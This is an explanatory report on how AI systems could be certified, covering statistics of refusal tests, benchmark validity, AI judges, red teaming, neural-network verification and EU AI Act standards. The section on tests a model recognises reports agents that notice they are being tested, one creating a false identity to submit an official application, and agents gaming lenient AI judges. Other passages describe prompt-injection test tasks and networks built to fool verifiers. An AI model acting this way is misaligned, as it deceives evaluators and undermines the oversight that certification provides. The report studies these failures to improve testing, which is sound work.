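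The search tool may make the old test inadequate. The chatbot could refuse to write bomb-making instructions but link to a web page that contains them. It could still score 99% on a test that counts only what it writes itself. The scheme owner would need to add a requirement for the tool, or the certificate would have to exclude it. The laboratory should then test the new model, prompt and tool together, because a model that passes with the old prompt may fail with the new one.

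Frequent retesting can let a system that falls short of the standard pass by chance. Suppose the pass mark is 990 refusals in 1,000 trials, and a company submits 12 slightly different versions in a year, each with a true refusal rate of 98.5%. Each version has only about a 12% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is more than 75%. A scheme should therefore limit repeat attempts or take earlier failures into account when judging a new version.

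Good chatbots, by contrast, can fail by chance. One with a true refusal rate of 99.5% passes a single test nearly 99% of the time, but has about a 15% chance of failing at least one of 12 monthly tests. Withdrawing the certificate after one narrow failure would be harsh, so the scheme could allow one larger retest if its rules set the retest's size and pass mark in advance.

A reasonable compromise for fast-changing products would be an automated test for every release, a full assessment after a change to the model or its tools, and a certificate that expires within months. This would cost more than a three-year certificate, and a company that changes its model every two weeks might prefer to go without one. ISO/IEC warn that the balance between assurance and the cost of surveillance can determine whether anyone uses a scheme.

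### What companies can buy now

Certification bodies already sell assessments of particular AI systems. BSI announced three new schemes on 14 October 2026, as reported in Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

The first is for biometric systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that identify people at a distance or try to recognise emotions. BSI reviews the technical documentation, the provider's quality management system and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and datasets. The service is a pilot while BSI seeks designation as a notified body, an organisation allowed to carry out the assessments the Act requires. Until BSI is designated, customers get help preparing for the assessment but not the legal certificate.

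BSI's second scheme tests applications built on large language models, including chatbots and summarisation tools. It comes closest to the refusal example because it tests the finished application with the customer's own data, prompts and safeguards. The tests can measure correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and the quality of summaries. Customers receive an evaluation with strengths and areas for improvement. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* advertises "defined, measurable criteria", but a buyer who sees the results should ask what those criteria were, because a chatbot that explained how to make a bomb might still score well for correctness and relevance.

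The third scheme examines how well a company manages the risks of one AI product. A company that passes gets a technical report, BSI's Mark of Trust and a certificate that refers to ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST's risk management framework. Since ISO/IEC 23894 contains no requirements, BSI must have set its own criteria for passing.

| Service | What it covers | What the customer gets | Accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
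| BSI, biometric systems | A high-risk biometric system and its provider's quality system | Preparation for the legal assessment, during the pilot | Advertised as accredited, but BSI isn't yet a notified body |
| BSI, language models | How a finished application performs | An independent evaluation | None reported |
| BSI, risk management | How a company manages one product's risks | A certificate, a report and a mark | None reported |
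| IEEE CertifAIEd | Adherence to ethical criteria | Certification under IEEE's programme | Unclear |

BSI calls its biometric service "accredited conformity assessment" in its list of AI services. Accreditation doesn't give a body the legal role that designation does, so the two descriptions don't contradict each other. The Dutch accreditation body accredited DEKRA, a German testing company, to assess the same kinds of biometric system, but as of October DEKRA hadn't announced a designation either. Biometric Update mentions no accreditation for BSI's other two schemes, and BSI's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't cover them.

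IEEE, an engineering association that also writes standards, has its own certification programme. IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* presents it as a way to show adherence to ethical criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE also certifies individual professionals, so a buyer should check whether a supplier's certificate names the product or a member of staff. Even an excellent assessment of transparency and privacy would be weak evidence that a chatbot refuses dangerous requests.

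Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* describes a voluntary German quality standard for lower-risk AI, which the research institute is developing with testing and auditing companies. BSI offers certification of AI agents under the name AIUC, which includes an audit and tests of safety, security, reliability and operational controls. That certification is the closest match for the company with the refund agent, though its customers would still want to know whether the tests included pressing the stop button during a payment.

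## Are AI verification methods reliable enough to standardize?

Suppose a certifier presses the refund agent's stop button during a payment, and the agent stops in time. A buyer would still want to know whether it would stop again tomorrow, whether another laboratory would get the same result, and whether the test resembles a real emergency. Evaluators can rarely answer all three questions about today's AI tests, though some kinds of test do much better than others.

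### What a sound method has to show

A method is repeatable if one laboratory gets nearly the same result when it tests the same system again with the same staff, settings and equipment. It is reproducible if different laboratories get nearly the same result. Reproducibility is harder because laboratories use different software and interpret the instructions differently. Certificates depend on reproducibility because companies could otherwise choose the most lenient laboratory.

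A laboratory also has to know its uncertainty, meaning how far its result could plausibly lie from the true value. A measured refusal rate of 99.2% is weak evidence of meeting a 99% threshold if the true rate could easily be 98%.

A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A spelling test can give the same score every time and still be a bad test of honesty.

A verification method resists gaming if its results stay reliable even when someone wants a particular outcome. This is harder to achieve for a chatbot than for a steel beam, because a developer can train the chatbot on the test questions, and the chatbot may behave differently if it detects signs that it is being tested.

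### Working out the uncertainty

Government AI institutes have been testing models together to learn how to test them well. An early exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, in which institutes from eight countries and the European Commission tested AI agents.

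In one half of the exercise, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were requests for outright fraud. Others had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page the agent had to read. Still others were innocent but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a list of messages that included a password. Human graders decided whether the agent passed.

In English, the larger agent passed 57.1% of the tasks, or 89 of 156. If anything other than a pass counts as a failure, it failed 67. The usual rough calculation of a 95% confidence interval goes as follows:

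failure rate = 67 / 156 = 0.429

standard error = √(0.429 × 0.571 / 156) = 0.040

interval = 0.429 ± 1.96 × 0.040, or about 35% to 51%

If a laboratory always used this procedure, its intervals would contain the true rate in about 95% of its tests. This interval is very wide for a certificate. Narrowing it to plus or minus one percentage point would take about 9,400 tasks.

The rough formula is unreliable when failures are rare, as they should be in a product that merits certification. If a chatbot fails 3 of 1,000 refusal trials, the formula gives a range of −0.04% to 0.64% for its failure rate, which cannot be negative. An exact method gives about 0.06% to 0.87%. A standard should therefore specify the formula as well as the number of trials.

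Both formulas assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the 1,000 requests are 50 requests, each in 20 languages. A chatbot that complies with a disguised request in French is more likely to comply with it in Spanish. If results for translations of the same request have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 trials provide only as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 208, independent ones. That is too few to show with 95% confidence that the refusal rate is at least 99%, even if the chatbot refuses every request.

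NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on a larger set of similar questions. Suppose a model always gets the same 90 of 100 questions right. Its accuracy on those questions is exactly 90%, however often the laboratory repeats the test. But if the 100 questions are a random sample from the larger set, its accuracy on that set could easily be anywhere from 84% to 96%. Customers ask their own questions, so a certificate should normally rest on the interval for the larger set.

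### Benchmarks

Most benchmark papers lack basic statistical analysis. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

About 53% of the benchmark papers reviewed offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Most (78%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many reused readily available questions, such as those from exams that students sit without a calculator. These exams use convenient numbers, so a good score may not predict how a model handles awkward ones.

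Practice may have improved since 2024, but probably not enough. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

The joint exercise shows how easily a safety score can reflect an agent's ability instead of its safety. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because they couldn't carry them out, and the grading rules could count those failures the same way as unsafe behaviour. The Canadian team found the opposite problem in Farsi, where agents often began a harmful task but only partly finished it because they couldn't operate the translated tools. A certificate based on how much harm these agents completed would have counted their lack of skill as safety. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

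Repeatability was also poor for individual tasks. In the other half of the exercise, two models attempted each cybersecurity puzzle ten times. On one benchmark of 79 puzzles, one model had mixed results on 49% of them, solving each on some attempts and failing it on others. The other model had mixed results on 57%. A laboratory that makes one attempt at each puzzle could therefore get a noticeably different list of failures the next day.

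This problem takes little effort to fix. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so a standard could require five attempts. The right number might differ for other tests, but testers can find it with a short pilot.

Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools did not significantly change the results, so laboratories may not need identical set-ups to reproduce each other's results. However, the randomness setting did matter for one of the models, and faults in the test environment affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the models failed. Each institute varied different settings, which helps show what affects a result, but a committee would also need to know how much laboratories' results differ when they all follow the same procedure.

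### Who grades the answers

Grading may be the weakest part of these tests. Having people read thousands of replies is expensive, so evaluators often use another AI model to judge them. In the joint exercise, one AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the human graders, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

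Human graders didn't always agree either. Some thought it acceptable to send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, while others might not. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* identifies inconsistent grading by people and machines as one of the gaps that led the institute to run a further exercise.

Even a much better judge would give wrong results in the refusal test. Suppose a chatbot refuses 990 of 1,000 requests, and the judge catches all ten failures but wrongly marks 2% of the good refusals as failures. Those roughly 20 false failures lower the measured refusal rate to 97%, so a chatbot that meets the 99% requirement loses its certificate.

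A laboratory that knows its judge's error rates can correct for them. If m is the measured failure rate, e the share of good replies that the judge marks as failures and s the share of real failures it catches, then

true failure rate = (m − e) / (s − e)

In this example, that is (0.0298 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02), or 1%. But the laboratory has to estimate e by having people regrade some replies. If they find that the judge wrongly failed four of 200 good replies, its true error rate could be from about 0.5% to 5%. That range is far too wide to tell whether the chatbot fails 1% of the time. For rare failures, it would be simpler to have people check every reply that the judge marks as a failure, plus a large random sample of the rest.

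*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group of government institutes behind the joint exercises. The guide doesn't cover agents or tests of safeguards, so its advice only partly applies to the refund agent and the refusal test.

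### Tests that a model recognises

Some agents in the joint exercise remarked that they were in a simulation. In English, this happened on at least two tasks with one model and at least five with the other. In one case, the agent created a false identity and used it to submit an official application, while cautioning that people should use such simulations responsibly.

These numbers are small, and unrealistic tools explain much of the behaviour. But graders could count only the cases where the agent mentioned the simulation, so the true numbers may be higher. Suspecting a simulation could also raise or lower an agent's score. An agent that thinks nothing is real may do things it would refuse to do for a customer, while one that thinks an examiner is watching may behave better than usual. A larger sample doesn't help, because every extra trial has the same flaw.

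A model can also score well by satisfying the scoring rule without meeting its purpose. Some agents in the exercise began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People marked this as a failure, but the AI judges sometimes passed it because the agent hadn't completed the task. A developer who trained a model to score well with those judges might teach it to start malicious tasks and then pause, even if the developer didn't intend to cheat.

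Developers can also game a test more directly, by training on its questions. The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. Questions are hard to keep secret when the chatbot runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can read every request the laboratory sends. They might stay secret for only one test unless the developer hands over the model or agrees not to keep records of the requests.

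NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a programme that takes the first of those routes. Developers submit their models, and NIST runs them on data the developers never see, then publishes scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme started in July 2026 with three tests and results for one model, so it isn't yet evidence that the approach works on a large scale.

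### Red teaming

Red teaming can provide strong evidence that an AI system's safeguards fail, but not that they work. If a team gets a chatbot to explain how to make a bomb, the transcript alone is enough to show that the safeguards failed. When a team finds nothing, the chatbot may be safe, or the team may have been tired, inexperienced or short of time.

It is hard to set a pass mark for red teaming. A skilled team finds more than a novice one, so reproducibility depends on who does the work. Experts choose attacks they expect to succeed, so the share that works is a poor measure of how often ordinary customers would see a failure. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future standard, also notes that people in AI use "red teaming" in ways that conflict with one another and with its use in other fields.

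A standard could still require two teams to work separately and report how much their findings overlap. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and 3 are the same. A method biologists use to count fish in a lake gives an estimated total of 20 × 15 / 3, or 100. Together the teams have found 32, so about 68 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. The estimate is crude, but a certifier would learn more from it than from a list of 32 weaknesses that the developer reports having fixed.

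Certifiers can make good use of red teaming without a numerical pass mark. A certification scheme could specify the team's qualifications, its access to the system and the number of hours it works, and require certifiers to withhold the certificate while any serious finding remains open. This would make the testing effort comparable between products, but it would not make the results comparable.

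### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification has the best evidence behind it, because researchers have held an annual competition between verification tools since 2020. For each problem, a tool has a limited time to prove that a neural network has a given property or produce a counterexample. It earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, which discourages guessing. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 3,618 problems in the latest round.

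The networks vary enormously in size:

| What the network does | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Helps show that a controller is stable | 275 | 6 |
| Classifies sentences | About 4,000 | 30 |
| Advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | About 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifies small images (a vision transformer) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifies small images (a conventional network) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
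| Classifies photographs | 138 million | About 150,000 |

A language model with 100 billion parameters would be more than 700 times bigger than the largest of these. A network's inclusion in the competition also doesn't mean that the tools can prove much about it. Some of the problems for the photograph classifier change only a single pixel. The vision transformers were deliberately kept to two or three layers because transformers are so hard to verify, and they classify only about 60% of images correctly.

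NIST wrote in its 2025 outline that formal verification of large models is "not generally achievable". That still seems right for whole language models, but it is too pessimistic about small networks in machinery and aircraft, where a certifier could use formal verification tools now.

The best tools rarely make mistakes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main track and got none wrong. The entrants together, excluding one tool that relies on sampling and doesn't offer real proofs, gave more than 11,600 correct answers and seven that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

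However, that count depends on how the organisers treat rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so some counterexamples worked on one machine but not another. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, they accepted more counterexamples, and the number of wrong answers rose from seven to 58. For 2026, they tightened the rules and fixed the exact software versions for checking counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible in the competition but does not settle which verdict is right.

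Rounding can also invalidate a proof. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes a common mathematical function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that a dishonest developer could exploit the gap. They built networks that detect features of the computer they run on and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. So a certificate based on a proof should name the hardware and software as well as the network, and the proof should account for how that hardware and software round numbers.

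Validity is a bigger problem when the inputs are words. The sentence classifier in the table could help a chatbot recognise requests for medical advice or questions about whether it is human. Its designers used a separate language model to turn each sentence and several paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the resulting points. A tool can prove that the classifier treats every point in the box alike. But a user may phrase a request in a way that falls outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

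### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems can now write long mathematical proofs in a form that a small program can check. A certifier would have to trust the program and the statement of the theorem, but not the AI that wrote the proof.

In two months, a team at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's coding agent to write vibecheck, a verifier that came second in the 2026 competition. The competition doesn't yet require tools to supply a checkable proof when they report that a property holds, though Kaulen and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal. Until then, a certifier who relies on such a tool has to trust thousands of lines of code, even if nobody has read them all.

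Better proof-writing could extend formal verification to larger networks and more complicated properties. But if a chatbot gives dangerous advice in response to even one strange sentence in a billion, no valid proof that it always refuses can exist, because the claim is false. People would also still have to state precisely what they want. For example, someone would have to define "help with a crime" mathematically, and a valid proof based on a bad definition could be useless.

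The most promising use may be in the ordinary software around an AI model. The company with the refund agent could route every payment through a small program that rejects a second refund on the same order. AI could write a proof that the program always does this, whatever the agent requests. The property is precise, the program is short, and the proof would still hold if the company changed the model. The proof wouldn't show that the agent gives the first refund to the right person, which would still need testing.

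### Checking a developer's evidence

Auditing a developer's own evidence avoids some of these difficulties. The auditor can see training records and failed tests that outside testers cannot. But the audit still has every weakness of the tests that produced the evidence, including an unreliable judge or leaked questions.

There seems to be little research on whether two auditors would reach the same verdict on the same AI developer. The benchmark review offers indirect evidence, because Bean and colleagues had 46 papers reviewed twice, with experts answering the same 30 multiple-choice questions about each one. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A checklist evidently doesn't guarantee consistent answers, though auditors might agree more often because they have more training in a common procedure and can ask the developer questions.

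Sampling limits auditors too. Suppose a developer reports 40 failures in 5,000 refusal trials, a passing score of 99.2%, but has mistakenly marked another 25 failures as refusals. The correct score is 98.7%, which is a fail. An auditor who regrades 100 randomly chosen refusals has about a 40% chance of finding any of the 25 mistakes. It would be better for the auditor to choose new requests and watch the developer run them, which also makes it harder to leave out bad results.

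The Gujarat experiment suggests that it matters who picks the auditor. A standard for auditing AI evidence could set the sampling rules, but it couldn't remove the auditor's incentive to please the client.

### Is it too early?

The case for waiting is that an ISO standard would give weak methods undeserved authority. Once buyers and regulators rely on a test, developers will optimise for it, and a committee would need years to replace it. A benchmark that is hard when drafting begins may be useless by the time the standard is published, because every good model will get nearly full marks.

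NIST has been cautious for this reason. In 2025 it outlined a document to propose to SC 42 through the American committee. The document would provide only a general framework, because the field was moving too fast for specific technical standards. In July 2026 NIST was still at the outline stage and had no plans to focus on particular methods.

In August, NIST published a related draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own evaluations rather than rely on one-size-fits-all tests. This makes sense for a hospital choosing a system for its own wards, but it is less helpful for certification because organisations that build different tests can't compare their results.

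Delaying a standard doesn't keep weak methods off the market, because certification bodies already sell assessments of AI products and, without a standard, each can choose its own method. People who advise NIST have asked for AI standards that arrive quickly and draw on a wide range of expertise and perspectives, and the agency admits that it is hard to do both.

### Fixing the protocol and changing the questions

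A committee can avoid much of the dispute by standardizing the procedure but not the test items. The verification competition has kept its basic scoring the same from year to year while researchers contribute new networks and properties. Similarly, the International Network recommends that benchmark comparisons always use the same scoring criteria and graders, but that evaluators be allowed to adapt the prompts if they want to find out the most each model can do.

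For the refusal test, the division could look like this:

| In the standard | Open to change |
|---|---|
| What counts as a refusal | The requests |
| How to sample requests across languages and kinds of disguise | The list of known disguises |
| How many attempts to make, and how to calculate the uncertainty | Extra trials for riskier products |
| How to check the judge against people, and how much error to allow | The AI model that acts as judge |
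| What to report, including failed attempts and software versions | The software |
| How to compare a new set of requests with the old one | The chatbots used for the comparison |

The last row is easy to overlook. Suppose laboratories keep a reference chatbot that never changes, and it refuses 98% of the requests in the 2027 set but only 95% of those in the 2028 set. The new requests must be harder, so if the pass mark stays at 99%, a company could lose its certificate even though its product is as good as before. Laboratories should therefore run both sets on several reference chatbots and adjust the pass mark or the mix of requests. The statistical models that NIST tested on 22 language models could help, since they estimate the difficulty of each question separately from the ability of each language model.

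An accreditation body could also use reference systems to test laboratories, for example by sending them a chatbot with known faults and checking which ones find the faults. The verification competition already tests tools in a similar way. One of its problem sets contains only false properties with counterexamples that are hard to find, so any tool that reports a proof has a bug.

A protocol can also be standardized too early. The competition adopted a common format for writing properties in its second year, but the format had no well-defined syntax, and different tools interpreted it slightly differently. A version with a formal grammar was not released until 2026. In the joint exercise, the institutes had to rewrite the instructions for their AI judges because the first version, which listed only ways to fail, was hard to apply. If ISO had published the first version of either protocol,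 laboratories would have spent years working around its mistakes.

Committees should therefore start with the methods evaluators already understand. Rules on reporting uncertainty, repeating trials and checking AI judges against people could go into a standard now. So could proof methods for small networks, if the requirements address the rounding problem. A refusal test for text chatbots looks suitable for a Technical Specification once several laboratories have tried it on the same release and published how far their results differ. The institutes are still working out what should count as a pass for agents.

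## What does European law add?

Companies can ignore an ISO standard unless a contract or a law requires them to follow it. The European Union's AI Act doesn't make standards compulsory either, but it presumes that a company following certain European standards meets the parts of the Act those standards cover. A verification method in one of these standards would therefore matter to every company that sells the relevant kind of AI in the EU.

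The standards now in preparation are for "high-risk" systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes two groups of these systems. The first is uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, biometrics and law enforcement. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The customer-service chatbot that must refuse to help with explosives would normally be in neither group. Its owner has to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but the high-risk rules don't require a refusal test. A program that screens job applications is a better example of a system the standards would cover.

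### How a standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, to write standards for AI. It replaced that request with an updated one in June 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Experts join the committee through their national standards bodies, as they do at ISO.

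According to the European Commission, the request covers ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

The European Commission closely follows the drafting of the standards but doesn't write them. It told the European Ombudsman, who was investigating a complaint about the process, that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. The observers explain the law and point out problems early, but they don't vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. CEN and CENELEC must also report on their progress every six months.

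Once a standard is finished, the Commission checks whether it provides the protection the Act requires and fits the request. If so, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, and the presumption of conformity begins. An annex matches the standard's clauses to articles of the Act, so a company can see which legal duties the presumption covers. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

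### When an outside body must check

The presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof. If the company with the screening program follows a cited standard on risk management, an authority that thinks the company has broken the risk management rules would have to prove it. Without the standard, the company would have to show that its own approach met those rules.

For a screening program, the company assesses its own quality management system, technical documentation and design process, and then signs a declaration that the program complies. This isn't certification, because the Act doesn't require anyone outside the company to check any of it.

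Article 43 sets out who must assess each kind of system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text with this year's changes marked. The table simplifies it.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Do harmonised standards affect this? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit scoring and most other Annex III uses | The provider | No |
| Biometrics | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied the relevant standards | Yes |
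| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | Sometimes |

A notified body, which a national authority designates, examines the quality management system and the technical documentation and issues a certificate if both comply. The certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five years for AI in a regulated product.

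For biometrics, standards can reduce independent checking. A provider may assess itself if it applies standards cited by the Commission for all the technical requirements. Otherwise, it must go to a notified body. The Commission hasn't yet cited standards for those requirements, so providers can't currently assess themselves. That helps explain why BSI wants to become a notified body for biometric systems.

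The Act also requires a new assessment after any substantial modification, whoever did the first one. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider described in advance don't count as substantial. This is clearer than the early ISO draft on AI schemes, which had no settled rule for updates, but assessors will still have to argue about what "substantial" means.

### The first complete case

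EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard to complete the whole process. Public enquiry on the draft, CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025), began on 30 October 2025. A catalogue entry at iTeh Standards shows that the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, and Digital Policy Alert gives 12 July as the date of adoption. On 14 October, the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The citation came 349 days after the enquiry began and about three months after adoption.

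According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the citation gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. On 23 July, 12 weeks before the citation, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) credited the standard with "presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". This was premature and too broad, since the presumption covers only one of the Act's requirements.

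The October 2025 draft defines quality as compliance with all the Act's rules for providers. Its clauses cover compliance strategy, staff competence, design, data, suppliers, changes to AI systems, monitoring after release and reports of serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights the system could affect.

The draft also has a clause of little more than a page on verification and validation. It has no normative references, which are other documents that users must apply. So a company could follow the draft without using any particular ISO test or meeting any particular pass mark.

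EN 18286 is useful to a provider that has to set up a quality management system, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* goes too far in declaring that it "changes everything". The screening company could follow every clause and still get no presumption that its program is accurate, that it used suitable training data, or that recruiters can properly supervise it. Those requirements are in other articles, and the standards for them aren't ready.

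### Why not just use ISO/IEC 42001?

The European Commission asked for a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match those of the quality management system that the AI Act requires. Risk assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 starts from the company's own objectives, but the Act requires providers to deal with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights even when those risks don't threaten the company's objectives.

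This seems a good reason to write a separate standard, though companies that want both must now meet two sets of requirements. The draft of EN 18286 includes a table comparing its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could reuse much of its work.

The European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 is no substitute for EN 18286. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) confirms that it has no technical changes from the international edition. The catalogue of Estonia's standards body, EVS (2026), lists no EU directive or regulation for it. A standard with "EN" in its name therefore doesn't necessarily give those who follow it a presumption of conformity with EU law.

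### How an ISO test could get into European law

CEN and ISO have cooperated for decades under the Vienna Agreement. European standards bodies can adopt an ISO text in full or refer to it in their own standards, and can also vote on it while it is still a draft. According to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, one such draft, ISO/IEC 24970, was waiting for its European ballot when the enquiry on EN 18286 began.

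Once CEN and CENELEC adopt a European standard, their members in 34 countries, including Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye, have to publish it unchanged as a national standard. An ISO test adopted this way would reach a large market quickly. But it would have legal effect under the AI Act only if the Commission had requested a standard on that subject, found that the test met the Act's requirements, and cited it.

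News reports can confuse these steps. 24 Chasa published a Bulgarian article in November 2026 titled *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект* ("EU adopts Chinese standard for data quality in AI"). The standard is international, though China led its development. China's market regulator expects it to be an important technical basis for assessing conformity with European rules. That may turn out to be right, but adoption alone doesn't give a presumption of conformity.

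For most verification methods, a reference in a European standard looks more promising than full adoption. For example, ISO/IEC's draft on statistical tests of robustness leaves the failure threshold to the user. A European standard could require providers to use those tests, and add the threshold and the kinds of input to test. The ISO committee would not have to agree on what European law requires. But if ISO later revised the method, JTC 21 and the Commission would have to decide whether to accept the new edition.

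### The standards that could contain tests

Verification methods would fit best in the standards on accuracy, robustness and conformity assessment. All three were still in development in October 2026, as was every other standard the Commission had requested except EN 18286 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026).

The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness. It doesn't set a number, and no single number would suit both a screening program and a surgical robot, but an accuracy standard could still specify what to measure.

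Suppose testers run the screening program on applications from 600 men and 400 women who are all qualified for the job. It wrongly rejects 20 of the men and 40 of the women. Its error rate is 6% overall, 3.3% for men and 10% for women. If the limit is 8%, the program passes on the overall rate but fails on the rate for women. A standard that required only "the error rate" would let the company report the 6%.

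If the accuracy standard let each provider choose and justify its own limit, as the ISO/IEC robustness draft does, the company could pick 12% and all its figures would pass. That is tolerable in a voluntary ISO document because a customer can ignore the result. In a cited harmonised standard, the presumption of conformity would protect the company's choice, and an authority would have to show that 12% was too high. The Commission therefore has more reason than ISO to insist on limits, or at least on strict rules for choosing them. It could refuse to cite an accuracy standard that had neither.

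Most Annex III providers will assess themselves, so the standard on conformity assessment could be useful for defining a competent self-assessment. It could specify how the screening company should choose test applications and what records it should keep. A notified body could use similar rules to assess a biometric system.

None of this covers the general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents, which have their own chapter of the Act. A harmonised standard for these models would also give a presumption of conformity, but European Parliament Research reports that the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. The Commission points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which can help them comply but doesn't give the same presumption. A standard test of whether a large model refuses dangerous requests doesn't clearly fit into the current programme.

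### Why the standards are late

CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. In a 2025 post, Smith blames a tight timetable, limited resources and the difficulty of reaching consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. He also points out that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no established state of the art. More meetings can help with the first three problems, but the last needs research. Evaluators still work with unreliable benchmarks and AI judges, which suggests that much of that research remains to be done.

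Harmonised standards are often late in EU product law. Manufacturers of radio equipment had none for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for an expensive assessment by a notified body. Biometrics companies are now in a similar position. The cement industry has waited more than a decade for one standard to be revised, and Smith suggests that AI might be harder to standardise than cement.

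In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on two exceptional measures to speed up the standards, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. First, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would then go to the working groups for final comments. Second, CEN and CENELEC could publish a draft without the usual final vote if it got a positive result at the enquiry stage. They hoped to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

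Experts outside the small group had good grounds to object, because they would see a nearly finished text and have less opportunity to change its basic approach. Skipping the final vote is more serious, because CEN and CENELEC planned to leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. If a national body supports the draft on robustness but notices that it doesn't require tests on applications written by non-native speakers, and the draft passes, the published standard will have the same gap. A company whose program fails such applicants could then benefit from the presumption until the next edition, unless the Commission refuses to cite the standard or restricts the citation.

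CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders, and that JTC 21 would start on the next version immediately after publication. The enquiry is a limited safeguard, because a national body that wants a serious mistake corrected before publication has to vote against the whole draft. Its members may hesitate to do that when governments and companies are complaining about delays.

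The accelerated procedure might be reasonable for a logging standard. It is riskier for a new verification method, because laboratories that have tried to use the method may not comment until the enquiry stage. EN 18286 appears to have had a formal vote after all, since its catalogue entry records one. Wider doubts about the process remain. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports one result of the complaint, a request that the Commission make the drafting more transparent.

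### More time for high-risk systems

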